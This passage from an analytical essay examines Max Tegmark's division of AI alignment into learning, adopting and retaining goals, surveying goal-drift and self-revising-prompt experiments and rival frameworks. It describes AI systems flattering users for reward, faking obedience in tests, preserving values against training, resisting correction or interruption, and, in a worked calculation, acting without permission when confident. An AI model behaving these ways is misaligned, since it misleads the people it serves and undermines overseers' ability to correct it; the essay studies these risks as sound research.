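They also show how a series of sensible changes to an AI's goals can end badly. An AI that makes paperclips and another that makes thumbtacks form an alliance, and to gain each other's trust, each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their mixed goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker has now consented to two changes that leave it wanting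 to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by making sure, at the first change, that it would refuse any later change that was bad by its original goal. Without a safeguard like this, an AI with human-friendly goals could give them up through a series of bargains, each acceptable under the goals it held at the time.

An AI might also change its values because an argument persuades it. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad warn that an AI that first encounters evolutionary debunking arguments after training could predictably shift its values. These arguments hold that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, and that our values are therefore unjustified. Dale and Saad compare this to discovering that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you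 a pill that causes the belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

They don't think developers can solve this by hiding the arguments. The premises are scattered through large bodies of text, and a capable AI might infer that someone had suppressed the arguments because they were persuasive. Training an AI to accept only some debunking arguments is also risky. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal instincts might also reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

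This makes the mechanism behind Tegmark's worry about banality more specific, but it applies only to AIs whose values respond to moral argument. A paperclip maker could accept that its goal had no justification and keep making paperclips. An AI trying to do what is right, or what people would want if they were better informed, would have to take the argument seriously. Dale and Saad add that alignment might require some revisions, since people may want their values to take such evidence into account.

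### Drift under outside pressure

Most tests on current models don't measure the choice Omohundro and Bostrom describe, in which an AI inspects a proposed change to its goals and accepts or refuses it. Retraining can alter a model's goals from outside, and text in its context can pull its behaviour away from its instructions, but neither requires the model to make that choice. Researchers have seen a model act to preserve its values during training, which is closer to what the argument predicts.

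Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift caused by context. They had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. They then used emails and news articles to pressure the model towards the other goal, without instructing it to switch. The drift score was the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model put into stocks suited to its original goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. The researchers averaged the results over 20 versions of the simulation.

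When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for making profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to the other. The longer this phase lasted, the more the models drifted after it should have ended, which is an early sign of how an instrumental goal might displace a final one.

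Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the trading test. In some runs, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited, as if they could identify the goal but not fully act on it.

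Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the instructions halfway through. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. This may not show goal retention, because the models may have missed the change. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The results also depended on the setting. When the task was to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance, most models that inherited a record of drift returned to the assigned goal, although many people would have preferred them to drift towards treating the sickest first.

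### Models that revise themselves

Self-revision is closer to what Tegmark had in mind. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work over up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The researchers also counted 170 violations of their rules in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44 they had set from a small calibration sample.

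These figures are weak evidence of whether the model kept its goals. The drift index tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's output, all of which could change while its goals stayed the same. The system was also designed to stop when drift passed the limit, which helps to keep the average low. The paper's reporting is also unreliable in places. It gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable result as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another.

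Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models more control over the process. Each began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). It could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it, then revise it again or stop. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was told to make itself happier, and three in which it was told to make itself better, for a total of 54. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

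Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs, from the first prompt the models wrote through the end of the longest run. No model wrote itself a value favouring deception, power-seeking or harm. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped the vocabulary for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Some of these losses happened because the model shortened its prompt. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with a prompt of eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The instruction to become happier had a larger effect. In eight of the 18 runs with that instruction, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user to help.

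The persistence of these values is only weak evidence of goal retention, because the models changed their prompts but not their underlying networks. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' prompts. The same unchanged network may have written the same values into each new version. The study also measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior, and the two may differ.

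The argument for retention requires an AI to predict the effects of changing itself, and Stroganov tested whether models could recognize the effects of revising their own prompts. He took test questions that the models had used to judge their revisions, generated new answers under the old and new prompts, and had the same model compare them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons, although it had described its revisions as major advances. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer one in three. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the newer version in seven of ten, but the two Claude models made most of their gains in their first revision. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, none of the models considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. If a model can't tell whether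 a new prompt has improved its answers, it is unlikely to foresee what a deeper change would do to its goals. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may judge their revisions better.

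## Is the three-part division the right one?

### Who uses it

Most people who use Tegmark's division are explaining his ideas. Tegmark repeated it in a keynote at a conference of the software company Dynatrace, using the same black rhino example as in his TED talk. The study-guide publisher SuperSummary restates it for students. *The future of artificial intelligence*, Math Scholar's review of the book, also restates it, but has society carefully define its goals first, a step Tegmark defers. One blogger opens an essay with Tegmark's sentence on the division from *Possible Minds*, then turns to what counts as a value and whose values an AI should have.

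Scholarly uses of Tegmark's division are hard to find. Hoang's *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) cites *Life 3.0* on the risks of AI but divides alignment into his own five steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Tegmark's later work and uses yet another division. The alternatives below therefore come from researchers who were pursuing their own purposes, not replying to Tegmark.

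In 2017 Tegmark presented the three subproblems as problems to solve, but by 2022 he was also giving them as reasons to try something else. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2022, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...*), he said that thinking hard about which goals to give machines was "the wrong way to think about it", because anyone who tries it must then make the machine understand the goals, adopt them and retain them.

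### Other ways to divide the problem

Suppose a café owner shows an AI assistant a business plan that counts the same income twice. The assistant tells her the plan is excellent, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. On Tegmark's division, if the assistant doesn't know she would want to hear about the error, it hasn't learned her goals. If it knows and praises the plan anyway, it hasn't adopted them. If it used to point out such errors but stopped after rewriting itself, it hasn't retained them.

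Many researchers instead separate outer from inner alignment, terms that come from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues use outer alignment to mean providing rewards that correctly specify what people want, and inner alignment to mean getting the network to learn a desirable goal. If raters gave high marks to undeserved praise, outer alignment failed because the reward was wrong. If they rewarded only accurate answers but every plan in the training data happened to be good, praise and accuracy always went together. The assistant could then have learned to praise even though the reward was right, which would be a failure of inner alignment.

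The division between outer and inner alignment is more useful for repairs. Developers would fix the first failure by changing how raters score answers and the second by adding bad plans to the training data. Tegmark would count both as failures of adoption if the assistant knew better. But the outer/inner division doesn't show whether it knew better, and researchers don't all draw the line in the same place. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, outer alignment also covers people's confusion about their own goals, such as when they pursue GDP per capita as a proxy for long-run flourishing.

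Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, treat that confusion as a failure at a separate step. A person must determine her goals and convey them to the AI, which must then carry them out. The assistant's developer may have thought she wanted satisfied users and realized too late that she wanted them to be better off. She may have known this but conveyed the wrong goal through the ratings. Or the assistant may have the right goal but be bad at accounts. Tegmark's three subproblems don't cover a developer who is wrong about her own goals or an assistant that is only incompetent. But Korinek and Balwit treat conveying a goal as one step, so an AI that misunderstood the goal and one that understood but ignored it would both count as failures at that step. They also warn that the steps "cannot be cleanly separated from each other".

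Hoang's five steps are closer to an engineering plan: collect data, infer the state of the world, learn which states people prefer, design rewards, and train an AI to earn them. The flattery might start with the data, if the ratings recorded how the café owner felt that afternoon rather than whether her café survived. Hoang hopes the steps are independent enough for researchers to work on them separately, though he says combining the second and third might be more efficient.

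The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), organizes the problem around what developers can safely test. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he limits his aim to preventing AIs from going rogue and disempowering humanity, a narrower goal than Tegmark's. His approach requires an AI to follow instructions where a mistake would be survivable, without faking its obedience. The AI must then keep following instructions where it could do catastrophic harm, and those instructions must rule out rogue behaviour. The main difficulty is that nobody can safely give an AI the chance to seize power to see whether it would refuse.

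Carlsmith would worry about an assistant that flatters a café owner if developers were rewarding lies they couldn't detect, because the assistant's good record in tests would then be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Such flattery is not going rogue, and he leaves open whether an AI that lies or cheats in small ways would also try to take over.

The table matches the parts of each division to Tegmark's subproblems.

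| Division | Learning | Adopting | Retaining | Outside Tegmark's three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment | No separate part | Both parts | No separate part | In some versions, confusion about our own goals |
| Korinek and Balwit | Conveying the goal | Conveying the goal | No separate part | Determining the goal; carrying it out competently |
| Hoang | Data, world model, preferences | Reward design, reinforcement learning | No separate part | Combining different people's preferences |
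| Carlsmith | Understanding instructions, which he mostly assumes | Following instructions in safe tests, without faking | Following them when more dangerous options appear | Writing instructions that rule out rogue behaviour |

Tegmark's division mainly adds retention. Carlsmith comes closest to discussing it, since he expects developers to face new, untested situations each time AIs become more capable. Hoang touches on it when he notes that the language an AI uses to describe the world will need redesigning as the AI improves, which could leave its goals referring to things it no longer recognizes.

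### Whose goals?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values we like later. He argues that the method of building an AI may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward over time, which resembles the utilitarian aim of producing as much happiness as possible. Rights, by contrast, forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good overall. If a designer represents a right as a penalty of 100 points, the agent will violate it whenever it expects to gain more than 100 by doing so.

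Gabriel's other argument is about learning our goals. If an AI learns values from behaviour, its developers have to decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. More data won't settle this, because people don't always choose what they ought to.

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's goals would not tell an AI how to combine them. Suppose three parties rank the options for Tegmark's retired man:

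- the man: garden alone, garden with the nurse, stay indoors
- his daughter: garden with the nurse, stay indoors, garden alone
- the company that supplies the robot: stay indoors, garden alone, garden with the nurse

Two of the three prefer gardening alone to gardening with the nurse, and two prefer gardening with the nurse to staying indoors. But two also prefer staying indoors to gardening alone, so each option loses a majority vote to another. Hoang includes such disagreements in his preference-learning step. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can guarantee a consistent group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others. Hoang proposes settling for a method good enough to avoid catastrophe.

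Tegmark does consider whose goals count. Later in the chapter, he warns that a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its owner would be like the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann "on steroids", and he calls it irresponsible to postpone the ethical questions until after someone has built one. But he also comes close to the simple thesis when he writes that only a solution to goal alignment would give us "the luxury of arguing about what goals to select".

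Tegmark condenses the ethical views he has encountered into four principles. The first, utilitarianism, is that we should maximize positive conscious experiences and minimize suffering. The second, diversity, is that a variety of good experiences is better than endless repetition of the best one. The third, autonomy, is that conscious beings should be free to pursue their own goals unless this conflicts with a more important principle. The fourth, legacy, is that the future should be one that most people today would consider happy, and not one that nearly everyone would consider terrible.

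Tegmark points out that if every conscious being has a right not to be harmed, it is unclear what predators may eat. If conscious programs have the same right, we may need limits on creating them to prevent a digital population explosion. He suggests that engineers begin with "kindergarten ethics", which hardly anyone disputes. In 2015, a suicidal Germanwings pilot crashed an airliner into a mountain by setting its autopilot to 100 feet. Tegmark thinks an autopilot should refuse such an instruction, and engineers could build one that did without first agreeing on a theory of ethics.

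By 2022 he was giving the question more weight. He told Wiblin and Harris in their interview that aligning machines with their owners would not be enough, because the incentives of people, companies and governments must also fit the wellbeing of humanity. He calls this "multiscale alignment" and cites the tobacco industry as a past failure, since it became powerful enough to influence the governments meant to regulate it. Korinek and Balwit similarly distinguish direct alignment, with an AI's operator, from social alignment, with everyone the AI affects.

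The objection is right that solving the three subproblems would not be enough. Adding a fourth subproblem at the end would not fully answer it, because developers already choose whose goals count when they collect data for the first subproblem, making AI learn our goals.

### Retention and correction

Retaining goals is good only if they are the right ones. In the 2014 discussion of Tegmark's paper, Wei Dai suggested that Tegmark had misread Bostrom, who had warned about goal retention because an AI given the wrong goals would resist people's attempts to change them. Tegmark answered that he planned to ask Bostrom about it the next day.

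Goals may be mistaken even when they seem right to the people who hold them. Tegmark raises this problem with his legacy principle when he asks whether we would want people from 1,500 years ago to have much influence over today's world. An AI that had retained their goals might still be defending slavery.

For the same reason, retention seems to conflict with corrigibility. Tegmark's account suggests a way to avoid the conflict. Developers would keep the AI corrigible while they tried out different goals, then make the goals permanent once they were satisfied. But this requires them to know when they have finished, and the example of slavery suggests they wouldn't.

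A better reply is that an AI could refuse to alter its own goals and resist pressure from outsiders, but still accept changes from people with the authority to make them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports this approach by giving the AI the more modest aim of following instructions safely, which leaves more room for error than long-term goals that it would pursue to the extreme. Retention would still be a problem, but such an AI would have to retain its willingness to take instructions, including instructions to change, rather than a complete set of human goals.

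### One training process

In Tegmark's account of the value-loading window, people change an AI's goals by replacing "those parts of its software and data that encode its goals". This suits a program with a separate list of goals. In a neural network, the same training process adjusts the same numbers to improve both what the model knows and what it tends to do, so nobody can simply swap one set of goals for another.

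Learning and adoption may therefore happen in the wrong order. An assistant might acquire a crude tendency to seek approval before it knows in any detail what its users want, and whatever it learned about them later would serve that tendency. According to Ngo and colleagues, this could get worse if a model that understands its situation exploits flaws in how people score it, because the reward could strengthen its habit of thinking about how to influence the scoring.

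Learning and adoption are still different things, despite this objection. A single upbringing gives a child both knowledge and values, and we can still ask whether an adult who knows what is right cares about it. We can ask the same about a model, and the experiments comparing models' stated values with their choices are early attempts to do so. But the objection is a reason not to tackle the three subproblems one after another. A developer who waits until a model understands human goals before trying to instil them may find that training has already instilled others.

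### Tegmark's later views

In 2022 Tegmark favoured an approach that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has promoted, in which people don't give the machine a fixed goal. It has to learn what they want piece by piece, so it has a reason to keep asking. Tegmark had already described the idea briefly in *Life 3.0*, under the learning subproblem, where he explains that a machine trying to satisfy its owner's goals should be cautious when it is unsure of them, and should accept being switched off because this would show that it had misunderstood.

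This would remove the need to install a complete set of goals, but the machine would still have to adopt the aim of satisfying its owner and retain it. Its willingness to defer also depends on how unsure it is. Suppose an action would be worth 10 points if the owner would approve of it on reflection and −10 if not. The machine can act at once or ask the owner, who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the machine thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, then:

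act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

ask first: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5

An AI that is unsure whether people would approve of an action does better by asking first. But if it is 95% sure, acting at once is worth 9 points and asking only 8.5, so it acts without permission. Hoang similarly worries that a superintelligence would probably believe it could do a better job than the people trying to interrupt it.

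Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that getting beyond "black boxes" that nobody understands was another technical challenge, as important as goals. His group at MIT had written a program that rediscovered 100 physics equations from tables of data. The program took an hour to find that planets move in ellipses, which Kepler had spent four years working out. Tegmark hoped that researchers could similarly extract what a neural network had learned and put it into a safer system that people could trust.

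In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building AI that provably meets requirements set by people. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents this as an alternative for those who think alignment is not feasible with current machine learning. It would be an alternative for some purposes. If engineers could prove that a payment system never sends money without the owner's approval, the system would be safe in that respect whatever goals the AI using it had adopted. If they also required a new proof before running each new version, they would not have to rely on the AI to retain its goals.

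But a proof guarantees only what the engineers have specified. They can write a precise rule about payments much more easily than one about giving a café owner honest and useful advice, which would require knowing what she wants. Provable safety could therefore replace adoption and retention where people can state exactly what they require, but it leaves much of the first subproblem, learning our goals, unsolved.

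Tegmark's recent public work has also dealt with controlling AI from outside. The Future of Life Institute's November 2026 podcast episode, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, was about loss of control. In February, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark called on lawmakers to put "red lines" for AI into law, so that people's safety and rights would not depend on "a company's internal policy".
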